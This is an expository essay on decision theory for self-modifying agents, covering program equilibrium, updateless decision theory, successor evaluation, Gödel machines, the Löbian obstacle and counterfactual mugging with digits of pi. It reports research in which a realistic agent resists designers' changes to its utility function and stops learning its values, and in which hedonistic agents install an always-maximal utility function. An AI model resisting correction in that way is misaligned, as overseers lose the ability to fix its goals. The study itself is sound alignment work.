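He accepts that an engineer designing an agent would care about its success over its lifetime, including which problems it would face. But even by this measure FDT might not win, because somebody might punish agents for using it. One commenter answered that no decision theory can overcome a punishment for having started with that theory, so the example doesn't count against FDT. However, a self-modifying agent may avoid the punishment if it can replace its program before anyone inspects it.

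The self-modification-only agent is in much the same position as Schwarz's engineer. It has good reason to choose a program by how well that program will do, whether or not the program's later choices are rational. Schwarz notes that an engineer could also build a vengeful causal agent, which would refuse blackmail because it wanted to bring the blackmailer down. That agent and an FDT agent might behave alike in every situation they ever face. If nobody inspects their code, the engineer has no reason to prefer one to the other, so we can't judge which decision theory is correct by success alone.

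For the same reason, wanting to become a certain kind of agent doesn't show that such an agent reasons well. A reward for believing that the sky is green could make it rational to write a program that believes this, but the belief would still be false. A large enough reward can make it rational to turn oneself into almost any kind of agent. A two-boxer can therefore want to become a one-boxer before the prediction and still think that taking both boxes is the rational choice.

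### Programs that read one another

Code also affects payoffs when programs read each other, even if nobody is prejudiced against any algorithm. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs and then chooses an action. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) traces the idea to work by McAfee in 1984. Tennenholtz drew on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

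In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Tennenholtz's program, which later writers call CliqueBot, cooperates if the two submitted texts are identical and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1, because it defects.

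CliqueBot responds to the text of its opponent's program, not how that program behaves. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a CliqueBot written in C++ and another written in Python will defect against each other. The table gives one player's payoff for several pairs of programs.

| Player's program | Other submits CliqueBot in C++ | Other submits CliqueBot in Python | Other always defects | Other always cooperates |
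|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot in C++ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| CliqueBot in Python | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Maximising expected utility alone can't settle this game, because the best program depends on what the other player submits. Suppose the other player submits the C++ version with probability c, the Python version with probability p, and otherwise a program that always defects. The C++ version is then worth 1 + 2c to the first player and the Python version 1 + 2p. The first player has to get c and p from M. But the second player makes the same calculation about the first, so each choice depends on an estimate of the other. If the first expects C++ and the second expects Python, the first submits C++, the second submits Python, and both get 1.

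Tennenholtz calls a set of programs a program equilibrium if no player could get a higher expected utility by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs. The mismatched pair fails this condition because either player could raise its payoff from 1 to 3 by switching to the other's version. Each program in an equilibrium must therefore be a best response to the programs the others actually submit, not just to those its author expected.

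More than one equilibrium satisfies the condition. Two C++ versions satisfy it, and so do two Python versions. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that a pair of programs that always defect also satisfies it.

Tennenholtz also proves that many other results are possible. Each player has a threat point, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. Both players' threat points are 1 in this Prisoner's Dilemma. Any combination of strategies, including random ones, that gives every player at least its threat point is the result of some program equilibrium. For example, the first player could always cooperate while the second cooperated half the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 4. Both would submit the same text, which assigns these roles and defects against any other text.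 Neither could gain by deviating, because a deviator gets at most 1.

Later programs are less sensitive to how their opponent's code is written. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used provability logic to construct agents that can cooperate without having identical code, and that never cooperate with an opponent that defects. Duclaux and colleagues discuss a version with limited resources, DupocBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof, no longer than a fixed limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the limit is high enough, two copies cooperate. The way a program is written still matters, though, because DupocBot defects against a cooperative opponent whose code is so convoluted that the proof exceeds the limit.

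Other programs simulate their opponents. One design cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain eventually stops, after an average of 20 runs if ε is 0.05. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that with three players, each run starts an average of 2 − 2ε new ones, or 1.9 for the same ε, so the simulations can multiply without end.

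Running time then becomes part of the game. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* models this by reducing payoffs as computation time increases. If each second cut the remaining payoff by a tenth, two programs that needed ten seconds to reach mutual cooperation would get about 1.05 each instead of 3, barely more than the 1 they could get by defecting at once.

Program equilibrium also differs from UDT in how it treats a change of program. To test for an equilibrium, we change one player's program and keep the other's text fixed. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out that the concept doesn't ensure that two matching programs would still have matched if one player had chosen differently. A UDT agent that is certain its copy will submit the same program can cooperate without reading the copy's code, like the agents in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma who were sure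 to choose alike. A pair of programs that always cooperate is not a program equilibrium, because a player who switched to defection alone would get 5. The UDT agent doesn't expect to get 5 by switching, because it expects its copy to switch too.

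## How should an agent evaluate the successor it is choosing?

An agent has to judge its own successor, which may have different goals and may rewrite itself again. The case for a separate rule for self-modification looks strongest here, because writing a successor, unlike pressing a button, can change the standard by which the agent will judge its later acts.

### Three ways to score a successor

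Everitt and colleagues compare three "value functions", formulas for the expected utility of an action that also changes the agent. In their main model, each action specifies the agent's next policy. In a second version, it specifies the agent's next utility function, and the successor follows a policy optimal for that function.

Let h′ be the history after the agent's next action and percept. Let u and π be the agent's current utility function and policy, and u′ and π′ the ones the action installs. The discount factor γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and V is the value of everything after h′, calculated by the same method. Each type of agent chooses the action with the highest expected score.

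| Agent | Score | Judges results by | Predicts later acts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | u′(h′) + γV^π(h′) | The utility function it will have by then | Its present policy |
| Ignorant | u(h′) + γV^π(h′) | Its present utility function | Its present policy |
| Realistic | u(h′) + γV^π′(h′) | Its present utility function | The policy it installs |

Suppose a warehouse robot's utility is the share of parcels it sorts correctly. It can modify itself today, and either it or its successor will sort parcels tomorrow. The table gives only tomorrow's score.

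| Modification today | Share sorted tomorrow | Hedonistic score | Ignorant score | Realistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A better sorting program | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| A faulty sorting program | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A utility function that always returns 1, after which the robot idles | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The hedonistic robot gives itself the utility function that always returns 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that installing this function at every step is optimal for any hedonistic agent, because it gives the highest possible total, which is 10 if γ is 0.9. This also holds if the agent correctly predicts how its successor will behave. The ignorant robot is indifferent between all four options, so it might install the faulty program by accident. Only the realistic robot picks the better sorting program.

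UDT's formula, EU_X(q) = Σ M(X, q, E) U(E), already evaluates a successor as the realistic agent does. The utility function U belongs to S and stays the same whatever S writes, and M has to predict the histories that would really follow, including what q would do in them. If M predicted the future as if S were still in charge, S would be an ignorant agent. To get a hedonistic agent, we would have to replace U with whatever utility function q has. One could still fit this into UDT's form by defining U as the successor's satisfaction, but an agent with that U would want satisfied successors and wouldn't care about parcels.

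Everitt and colleagues also show that evaluating a chain of successors requires no new kind of value. For every self-modifying policy, they construct an ordinary policy that takes the same world actions in response to the same percepts. The self-modifying policy's realistic value equals the ordinary policy's standard value. The result assumes modification independence, meaning that the modifications themselves affect neither percepts nor utility.

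### What the theorem guarantees

Their main theorem, Theorem 16, assumes modification independence and a realistic agent whose initial policy is optimal. It shows that, at every step and for every sequence of percepts, any policy the agent has since adopted acts as well by the original utility function as the initial policy would have.

The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act badly after some percept. The model gives every percept a positive probability, so naming that successor would have a strictly lower expected utility than naming the initial policy again, and an optimal agent won't do it. Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well according to their original utility function, since the realistic value is expected original utility. The theorem also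 shows that an optimal agent won't choose a harmful successor, however it breaks ties.

The guarantee in Theorem 16 covers only histories that the agent's own actions can lead to. A successor might respond badly after an act that it will never perform. That does no harm in this model, but it can when others predict the successor's behavior. Suppose a business partner offers a contract worth 50 only to agents that would pay compensation if they broke it. A successor that would refuse to pay doesn't get the contract, even if it would never break it. Modification independence rules out such a partner, so the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that faces one.

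Designers may also not want what the theorem guarantees. If they gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to change it. Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent meant to learn its values may modify itself to stop learning, and one meant to explore may stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility.

Real agents also make mistakes. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* studies ε-optimisers, whose choices may fall short of the best available by up to ε. From step t onwards, such an agent's expected loss can be as high as the smaller of

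ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ).

The second figure is the value of the agent's entire future if it gets the maximum utility of 1 at every step. The first figure grows exponentially because the agent discounts later losses. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at step 1, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε at step 1 also tolerates a much larger loss later.

For example, let γ be 0.9 and ε be 0.1, and suppose the agent gets 1 for every step on which it works. It starts a chain of programs, each of which installs the next. The first 44 work and the rest idle. The table shows how much value the idling loses, out of a possible 10, when judged from different steps.

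| Standpoint | Loss from idling after step 44 |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.097 |
| Step 23 | 0.98 |
| Step 45 | 10 |

At step 1 the loss is below 0.1, so an ε-optimiser may start this chain. An ε-optimiser that couldn't modify itself would still have to come within 0.1 of the best at step 45.

These are worst cases, and the paper doesn't claim that every such agent will deteriorate. Other errors don't grow like this. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, its loss is never more than 2ε/(1 − γ). With an error of 0.01 and the same discount factor, the loss is at most 0.2 out of 10, however many times the agent has modified itself. The losses from errors in its beliefs or discount factor also have fixed limits.

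Setting ε to zero recovers Theorem 16, though the paper proves only that it holds with probability 1 and reports counterexamples to the original, stronger statement. The two versions coincide if every percept has positive probability, as Everitt and colleagues assume.

If the agent really cares less about later steps, it loses less than 0.1 by starting the chain, which is within its tolerance. According to the paper, the problem is serious if designers introduced discounting only to make planning easier and really care about step 45 as much as step 1. But then the agent needs a better utility function or smaller errors, and a separate rule for choosing successors would not provide either.

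### Rules that demand an improvement

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* proposes a rule specifically for self-modification. It describes a program that starts with a proof searcher and axioms about its hardware, code and utility function. As soon as the proof searcher proves that a rewrite would be useful, the program carries it out. The rewrite can change any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Meanwhile, another part of the program deals with the environment. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this part can be an ordinary utility maximiser.

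Before switching to a rewrite, the machine must prove that switching now is better than continuing to search, not just that the rewrite improves on its present code. Suppose it has found rewrite A, which would bring a total utility of 12. If it searched for four more days, it would find rewrite B, which would bring 15 minus the utility lost by waiting. If each day of waiting reduces utility by 1, continuing the search would bring 11, so the machine should switch to A. If each day reduces it by 0.5, continuing would bring 13, so the machine should keep searching. Because rewrites must meet this requirement, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* calls them globally optimal.

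But the machine may be unable to prove either comparison. Its axioms can include probabilities for events in the environment, but whether the search will find B depends on a computation it hasn't finished. Suppose the old code is worth 5 if the search fails. An agent that gave the search a 60 per cent chance of reaching 13 would value waiting at 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 5 = 9.8, and would switch to A. The Gödel machine keeps searching until it has a proof. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* adds that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans won't find one either. This may be true of humans who have to prove their case from the same axioms, but others could accept A as a good bet.

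Requiring proof is therefore a way to meet the old standard. Hibbard likewise says that the Gödel machine fits the usual framework of maximising utility, except that it requires proof where other agents calculate. The machine can also be used with different standards. In his description, it maximises expected reward from the present until some final time. If the coin in counterfactual mugging had already landed heads, such a machine would write a successor that refuses to pay. But the utility function varies with the problem, so a designer could instead make the machine search for proofs about UDT's expected utility, calculated from the prior. If it found the proof, it would then write a successor that pays.

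In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard's agent chooses the action and next policy with the highest value. If several choices tie, it keeps its present policy when one of them allows that. Hibbard justifies this tie-break by asking why an agent would go to the effort of modifying itself for no improvement. He then proves that the agent never changes its policy function, assuming that the discount factor is constant and that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program.

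The rule only breaks ties, so it doesn't change which choices count as best. A rule that told the agent to accept any improvement it came across would be a new standard. If the present program is worth 10 and the alternatives are worth 12 and 15, an agent following that rule might stop at 12, whereas Hibbard's agent takes 15. If modifying itself requires effort, the agent can include that effort in its utility function, which removes the tie.

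Everitt and colleagues observe that Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents. In the warehouse, the ignorant robot gives every modification the same score, so under Hibbard's rule it would reject both the faulty program and the better one. A realistic agent doesn't need the rule's protection, because the successors that tie for best are equally good.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

An agent that acts only on proofs has trouble endorsing a successor like itself. Suppose an agent performs an act only if it can prove the act is safe, using a set of axioms and inference rules called T. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The successor will face situations the agent hasn't analysed, so the agent can't check every act in advance. The agent would like to reason that the successor will do only what T proves to be safe, that whatever T proves is true,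 and that all the successor's acts will therefore be safe.

To act on this reasoning, the parent has to prove it in T. For every act b, T would have to prove "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". By Löb's theorem (1955), if a theory that includes ordinary arithmetic proves "if f is provable, then f is true", it also proves f. No useful T can therefore meet the parent's requirement, because it would prove that every act is safe.

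Let b be the act of draining the coolant from a running reactor. If T proved that b is safe whenever T proves it safe, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that b is safe. The same argument applies to every other act, so a T that let the parent trust its successor in this way would prove every act safe. LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls this inability to establish trust by proof the Löbian obstacle.

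The parent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker theory. Suppose T3 can prove that whatever T2 proves is true, T2 can do the same for T1, and T1 for T0. An agent that uses T3 can then build one that uses T2, and so on, but the agent that uses T0 can't endorse any successor. Hibbard reports that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found this decline in 2013. A Gödel machine risks the same difficulty if it hands later rewrites to a new proof searcher, because it has to prove that the new searcher's rewrites will be useful too.

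Hibbard thinks agents can avoid the obstacle because the universe is finite. He cites an estimate that it can hold no more than about 10¹²⁴ bits of information over the next trillion years. An agent could therefore reason with a theory about a finite set of objects, in which every statement is decidable. In a world of three objects, for instance, "every object is safe" means the first is safe, the second is safe and the third is safe, and the agent can check each one.

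Hibbard accepts that such lists may be far too long for any agent to go through. The agent would then have to look for shorter proofs and might not find them. Hibbard also says only that he could not find a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorems for finite domains, not that he has proved there is none. Even if the parent knows that T is consistent, it still needs a manageable argument that its successor's acts will be safe. The finite universe removes the logical impossibility, but in practice the parent may be no better able to establish that it can trust its successor.

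Hibbard's other objection is more damaging to the whole approach. He argues that proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because they depend on assumed prior probabilities and on the reliability of the agent's memory. If he is right, an agent that insists on proof faces the Löbian obstacle without gaining certainty.

A UDT agent doesn't need proof, because M gives it probabilities. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. For example, an agent might be 99 per cent sure that its successor's conclusions about safety are right, and act on that. This removes the obstacle, but it doesn't show that the agent will be content with its successor.

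### When an updateless agent leaves itself alone

Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which a UDT agent has no reason to change how it decides. They say that a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent isn't motivated to change it over time, and that an agent at one moment "trusts" itself at another if it wouldn't prefer to modify that other version when given the chance.

They aren't satisfied with their result that UDT1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy under Policy Fairness, because UDT1.1 chooses all its responses in a single maximisation and so never has to trust a later decision. They want a result that meets what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Vingean principle, which allows for an agent that can't predict exactly what its successor will do. UDT1 is more suitable because it chooses one response at a time while uncertain about the others.

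But UDT1 can have a good reason to modify itself. In one of their examples, somebody asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for pressing one of each. Suppose its prior gives an 80 per cent probability that its other answer is red. Pressing green then has an expected value of 0.2 × $10 = $2 and pressing red has one of 0.8 × $5 = $4, so the agent presses red. If it could press green and also fix its second answer as green, it would expect $10, so it would strictly prefer to modify itself.

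Their second theorem excludes such cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good as the agent's actual policy, each response in it also looks at least as good as the agent's actual response. The button game violates this because pressing green twice is the better policy, but green looks worse than red when the agent considers one response alone.

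If Policy Coordination and Policy Fairness hold, UDT1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did prefer one. Policy Fairness implies that the effective policy, which produces the same outward behaviour without any modification, is worth just as much. Policy Coordination then implies that the effective policy's response in the present situation looks at least as good as the self-modifying action, which contradicts the supposition. Demski and colleagues concede that the agent's trust comes almost directly from an assumption that its decisions are good.

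Their third theorem replaces Policy Coordination with assumptions about how the agent reasons about itself. It reaches the same conclusion from five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each self-modifying action changes exactly one response, in a different situation, and can't install another self-modification |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing a response is worth the same as performing the look-alike action and giving that response anyway |
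| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects a response chosen by maximisation to be worth at least as much as the best combination available |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the response it finds best alone is also best in combination with its best ordinary action now |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it chooses by UDT1, although it needn't know what it will choose |

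Suppose an agent can fix its evening route in the morning. Forcing the coast road is worth 6. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this equals the value of only pretending to force it and taking the coast road anyway. The best combination of a morning action and an evening route is worth at least as much, say 8. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least 8 if its evening route is the one it would select by maximising over such combinations. Action Coordination ensures that UDT1 would select the same route in the evening, and the agent knows it will be using UDT1. It therefore expects at least 8 from leaving the choice until evening, and has no reason to force the coast road.

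Being updateless helps here because the agent uses the same prior in the morning and the evening. An agent that updated during the day might prefer a different route in the evening than it did in the morning.

This theorem satisfies the Vingean principle in part, since the agent doesn't need to know which route it will take. But it must know or overestimate how good that route will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. If the agent expected only 5 from its own evening choice, it would force the coast road.

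*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned follow-up, argues that small errors in this estimate do limited damage. If the agent underestimates the best combination by at most 0.2, no modification can look better than the best ordinary action by more than 0.2. However, this limit must hold for every available modification, and the agent will eventually stop modifying itself only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

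Limited Self-Modification is a severe restriction for an agent that writes whole programs. Demski and colleagues expect they can weaken it but think some limit will remain, especially for agents that learn. If a modification permanently changes infinitely many responses, the agent will never see all the consequences, so it can't learn from experience how good the modification was.

The third theorem therefore doesn't cover S, whose every output may replace all its later responses, but it could apply to a successor that S writes. If the successor uses UDT1, can take ordinary actions and meets the five assumptions, S can expect it not to prefer modifying itself further. But if the successor has limited computing power, its earliest beliefs about mathematics may be almost arbitrary, and so may the plan that looks best from them. Demski and colleagues only conjecture what additional conditions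 would produce a satisfactory tiling theorem for such an agent.

### When no successor is best

The results so far mostly assume that there is a best choice. McAllister doubted this in his discussion of UDT1.1 with Nesov. An agent's memories are part of its input, and it can't assume a limit on how much it will remember. It may therefore face infinitely many possible inputs, and so infinitely many mappings from inputs to outputs. UDT1.1 can't evaluate all of these one by one, and there might not be a best one.

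Nesov pointed out that anyone who states a problem about an infinite object must already have described it in finitely many words, and that an agent can work with that description. McAllister agreed that this could deal with infinitely long execution histories. Only M and U have to handle those, and Dai left open how they work. But Dai did spell out the search over mappings, and a finite description of the set of mappings doesn't provide a way to find the best one.

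McAllister also noticed that the sum over execution histories may have no definite value. For example, suppose a mapping leads to a utility of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total grows without limit. If two mappings both have infinite expected utility, the formula can't rank them, even if one always yields one more unit of utility than the other.

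Nesov answered that an agent can look for a good approximation. He compared this to defining as large a natural number as you can. More time and ingenuity will produce a larger one. McAllister accepted this but thought the theory would be better if it specified when such approximations are possible.

The model of Everitt and colleagues satisfies one such condition. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and later steps are discounted by a factor of γ per step. Two histories that agree for the first k steps can therefore differ in total utility by at most γ^k/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, everything after step 44 adds less than 0.1 to the total, so an agent that plans the first 44 steps perfectly comes within 0.1 of the best possible total. Because there are also finitely many world actions and percepts, an optimal policy always exists. The agent couldn't select that policy if it had no name for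 it, but Everitt and colleagues prove that one can always add the name.

UDT has no such guarantee, because its definition puts no limits on utilities and doesn't require discounting. Applying it to a problem with infinitely many programs requires either adding a condition that ensures a maximum or accepting an approximation. Approximations need care if the successor can modify itself again. In the earlier example, an agent that accepted a loss of 0.1 at the first step ended up with a successor that lost everything from step 45 onwards.

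### A chain of programs that never acts

A self-modifying agent can also fail by always leaving the work to its successor, a problem usually called the procrastination paradox. The calculations below do not come from any of the works discussed here.

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if it ever presses a button and 0 if it never does. Each day S can write one of two programs. "Press" presses the button at once, and "defer" waits until the next day and then runs S again. "Press" has an expected utility of 1, and so does "defer" if M assigns probability 1 to S writing "press" on some later day. If M makes this prediction every day and S always breaks the tie in favour of "defer", the agent never presses the button and gets a utility of 0.

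Hibbard's rule would break the tie this way, because "defer" keeps S and "press" replaces it. Keeping the present program is harmless if that program can also take ordinary actions, but an agent that can only modify itself can't act until it replaces itself.

M wrongly predicted that S would press the button later, but the opposite prediction would also be wrong. If M assigns probability 1 to S never writing "press" after today, "defer" is worth 0, so S writes "press" today. S would have done the same tomorrow if it had deferred, so M was wrong about what would follow from deferring. M can't be right as long as S breaks ties in favour of "defer" and M makes the same confident prediction every day.

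Either of two changes solves this version of the problem. S could break ties in favour of acting, in which case it presses the button on the first day. It could instead use UDT1.1, which compares whole policies. Pressing on any day is worth 1 and deferring forever is worth 0, so UDT1.1 rejects endless deferral however it breaks ties.

If waiting makes the prize larger, neither change is enough. Suppose pressing on day n is worth 1 − 1/(n + 1), which is 1/2 on the first day, 2/3 on the second and 3/4 on the third. If S expects to press tomorrow, waiting is always strictly better than pressing today, so there is no tie to break. UDT1.1 has no optimal policy to choose either, because never pressing is worth 0 and any policy that presses on some day is worse than one that presses a day later.

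Both versions prevent endless deferral by giving every program a whole number that limits how many more rewrites may follow. Each new program must have a lower number than the program that wrote it, and a program whose number is 0 must take an ordinary action. Since the numbers can't keep falling without going below 0, every chain of successors ends in an action.

If S starts with a limit of 3 rewrites before it has to write "press", it can press on any of the first four days.

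| Day of pressing | Value with a constant prize | Value with a growing prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4/5 |

With the constant prize, S gets 1 even if it breaks every tie in favour of deferring, because it must press by day 4. M's prediction that S will press later is now correct. With the growing prize, the limit creates a best day, so S waits for it and gets 0.8. A limit of 98 would have raised this to 0.99, so whoever sets the limit determines how much the agent can gain. The Löbian obstacle forces a similar countdown on agents that rely on proofs, since each successor needs a weaker theory than its parent. That countdown stops the agent from building successors it might want, whereas this one stops it from putting off acting forever.

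Discounting can also prevent the agent from waiting forever, provided that utility at each step has an upper limit. If the prize stays at 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, pressing today is worth 1 and pressing tomorrow is worth 0.9, so the agent presses today. If the prize grew by 20 per cent a day without limit, its discounted value would still rise by 8 per cent a day, and the agent would have a reason to keep waiting.

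A countdown changes which programs S may write, and discounting changes U. In either case, S can still rank the available programs by the same formula.

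## Should the agent modify itself once or decide afresh each time?

An agent that uses UDT1.1 can be an installer or a recomputer. An installer finds the best policy at the start, writes a program that carries it out, and never searches again. A recomputer leaves its code alone and repeats the search whenever an input arrives. The self-modification-only agent can imitate the recomputer by writing programs that pass each new input back to S.

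### When the two agents agree

Suppose both agents have the same available policies, the same M and the same U, and that a best policy exists. Suppose also that computation is unlimited, so every search finishes in time and returns exact values. Both agents then calculate the same expected utility for each policy and find the same set of best policies. If they break ties by the same fixed rule, they select the same policy f*. On any input X, the installer looks up f*(X) and the recomputer finds f* again and applies it to X, so they return the same output. They also earn the same amount, as long as nobody charges for rewriting or searching and nobody reads their code.

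Demski and colleagues mention both ways of running UDT1.1 and see little difference between them, because the agent doesn't reason much about other versions of itself in either case.

The condition on ties matters. Suppose one agent plays both parts in the two-copy game, answering as number 1 in the morning and as number 2 in the evening. The policies AB and BA are equally good, so the agent chooses between them by tossing a coin. The installer tosses once, follows the same policy all day and wins $20. A recomputer that tosses again in the evening switches policy half the time and wins only $10 on average.

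### What a longer calculation can add

Real agents have limited computation, so the recomputer may know more mathematics at its second search than at its first. Suppose somebody will pay the agent $10 tomorrow if it correctly names a distant binary digit of pi. Today the agent has no time to calculate the digit, so it assigns probability 1/2 to each of 0 and 1. A program that always answers 1 therefore has an expected value of $5. An agent that waits until tomorrow and calculates the digit before answering gets $10.

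The installer can get the $10 too, by writing a program that does the calculation tomorrow. It would lose the benefit of later calculation only if it installed a ready-made table of answers. An agent that writes programs can therefore commit itself and still learn, but it has to decide how its successor may use the results.

### A coin that is a digit of pi

In some problems, an agent would commit in advance to ignoring a result. *Doubts about Updatelessness* discusses a version of counterfactual mugging in which a distant binary digit of pi replaces the coin. If the digit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If the digit is 1, Omega gives the agent $2, provided Omega predicts that the agent would have paid if the digit had been 0.

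Let p be the agent's probability that the digit is 1. With a perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 and refusing is worth 0, so the agent should pay if p is above one third.

| When the agent chooses its policy | p | Value of paying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before calculating the digit | 1/2 | $0.50 | Pay |
| After calculating that it is 1 | 1 | $2 | Pay |
| After calculating that it is 0 | 0 | −$1 | Refuse |

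An agent that commits before calculating the digit writes a program that pays even if the digit turns out to be 0, while an agent that decides after the calculation refuses to pay if the digit is 0. Neither has observed anything new about the world, so the usual instruction not to update on observations doesn't distinguish between them.

The instruction to use "the same prior" is ambiguous. It could mean running the same program for M again with more time, in which case M now gives the true digit a probability of 1. It could also mean keeping the probabilities M gave at the start. An agent that keeps them is logically updateless, meaning it judges policies by the probabilities it held before it did certain calculations.

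Many people who would pay in the original problem hesitate here. A coin that landed heads could have landed tails, but if the digit is 0, a world in which it is 1 is impossible. It's unclear why anyone should pay for the sake of such a world. The case for paying is that before the agent knew which world was impossible, it would have wanted its successor to pay.

A program can combine this commitment with the bet on the digit. The next table compares three programs by their expected value before the calculation. It assumes that Omega predicts what each program would do if its own calculation returned 0. The comparison is new but uses the payoffs above.

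| Program | Bet | Omega | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the digit and pays Omega | $5 | $0.50 | $5.50 |
| Calculates the digit and uses it for both decisions | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Calculates the digit, uses it only for the bet, and pays Omega | $10 | $0.50 | $10.50 |

The last program is best because it learns the digit and ignores it only when dealing with Omega. An updateless agent therefore has no reason to avoid the calculation once it has decided how its successor will use the result.

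### Is there a fact about what the agent would have done?

The figures for Omega depend on whether the agent's calculation changes when Omega imagines a different digit. Suppose the digit is 1 and Omega asks what the agent would have done if the digit had been 0. If the imagined calculation returns 0, an agent that decides after calculating refuses to pay and gets no reward. If it still returns 1, the agent thinks it is in the world where Omega gives the reward, adopts a policy of paying, and gets $2. It still refuses when the digit is actually 0. Deciding late then has an expected value of $1 before the calculation, twice that of committing early.

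*Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that no general fact settles which of these would happen. Its example is a universal inductor, which builds on a logical inductor, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. These probabilities are rather like the prices in a market where many small programs, called traders, bet on the statements. The universal version takes theorems into account only when somebody conditions its probabilities on them. Once conditioned on enough early digits of pi, it gives a high probability to the true value of a distant digit.

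To make such an agent believe a false digit, Omega would have to mislead every trader that can compute the digit. Some traders use well-known algorithms or ones nobody has invented yet, some work on encrypted data, and some check themselves constantly and report an error if anybody alters a bit. Each deception would require others, until Omega had changed all of mathematics. A simpler case is an agent that chooses policies using singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into simpler parts. It makes no sense to ask what this agent would do if matrices had no such decomposition.

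The post calls the problem unfair if Omega changes only the most obvious calculations of pi, because Omega could then reward one inductor and not another when they differ only in how they think. For example, two inductors might both know the digit is 1. In inductor A, most of the influential traders calculate pi in ways Omega doesn't notice, while in inductor B, Omega finds and changes their calculations. Omega concludes that A would pay and B would refuse, so it rewards only A.

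This objection is strong against the idea that "if the digit had been 0" has a single correct meaning, but weaker against a predictor that runs a definite procedure. If Omega replaces the output of one known subroutine with 0 and runs the rest of the agent's code, there is a definite answer to what the agent would do. Omega could also avoid false arithmetic by picking a position in pi at random. If the digit there is 1, Omega checks what the agent does when asked about another position where the digit is 0. The agent then has an ordinary reason to pay, because its response to real zeros determines its reward when the digit is 1.

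*Doubts about Updatelessness* similarly suggests that these problems have more to do with controlling the computation the predictor runs than with caring about impossible worlds. If the agent knows how Omega will tamper with its probabilities, its best move is to rewrite itself so that it pays exactly when it detects the tampering. This works only if Omega simulates the rewritten program. If Omega instead imagines that the agent saw a 0 before the game began and rewrote itself to refuse, the agent gets nothing.

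An agent's prior can also be uncertain about the wrong part of mathematics. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* reports that a proposed agent was updateless about which logical theory it was in, but not about computations. Such an agent could be unsure which axioms hold and still be unable to disregard a digit it has calculated.

### How much to learn before committing

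An agent can sometimes gain by learning before it chooses a policy. *Doubts about Updatelessness* adds an auxiliary bit to the problem that the agent may look at first. The bit that decides the payoffs matches the auxiliary bit with probability 0.75. If the auxiliary bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, always paying is worth $0.50, as before.

Suppose the agent pays only if the auxiliary bit is 1. When it is 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. When it is 0, the agent refuses and gets nothing, whereas paying would lose $0.25 on average. The policy is therefore worth $0.625, more than always paying.

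This holds only if Omega leaves the auxiliary bit unchanged when it imagines the other result. If Omega instead always imagines an auxiliary bit of 0, it predicts that the agent would refuse and never rewards it. The agent still pays in the one case in eight where the auxiliary bit is 1 and the deciding bit is 0, so the policy now loses $0.125 on average.

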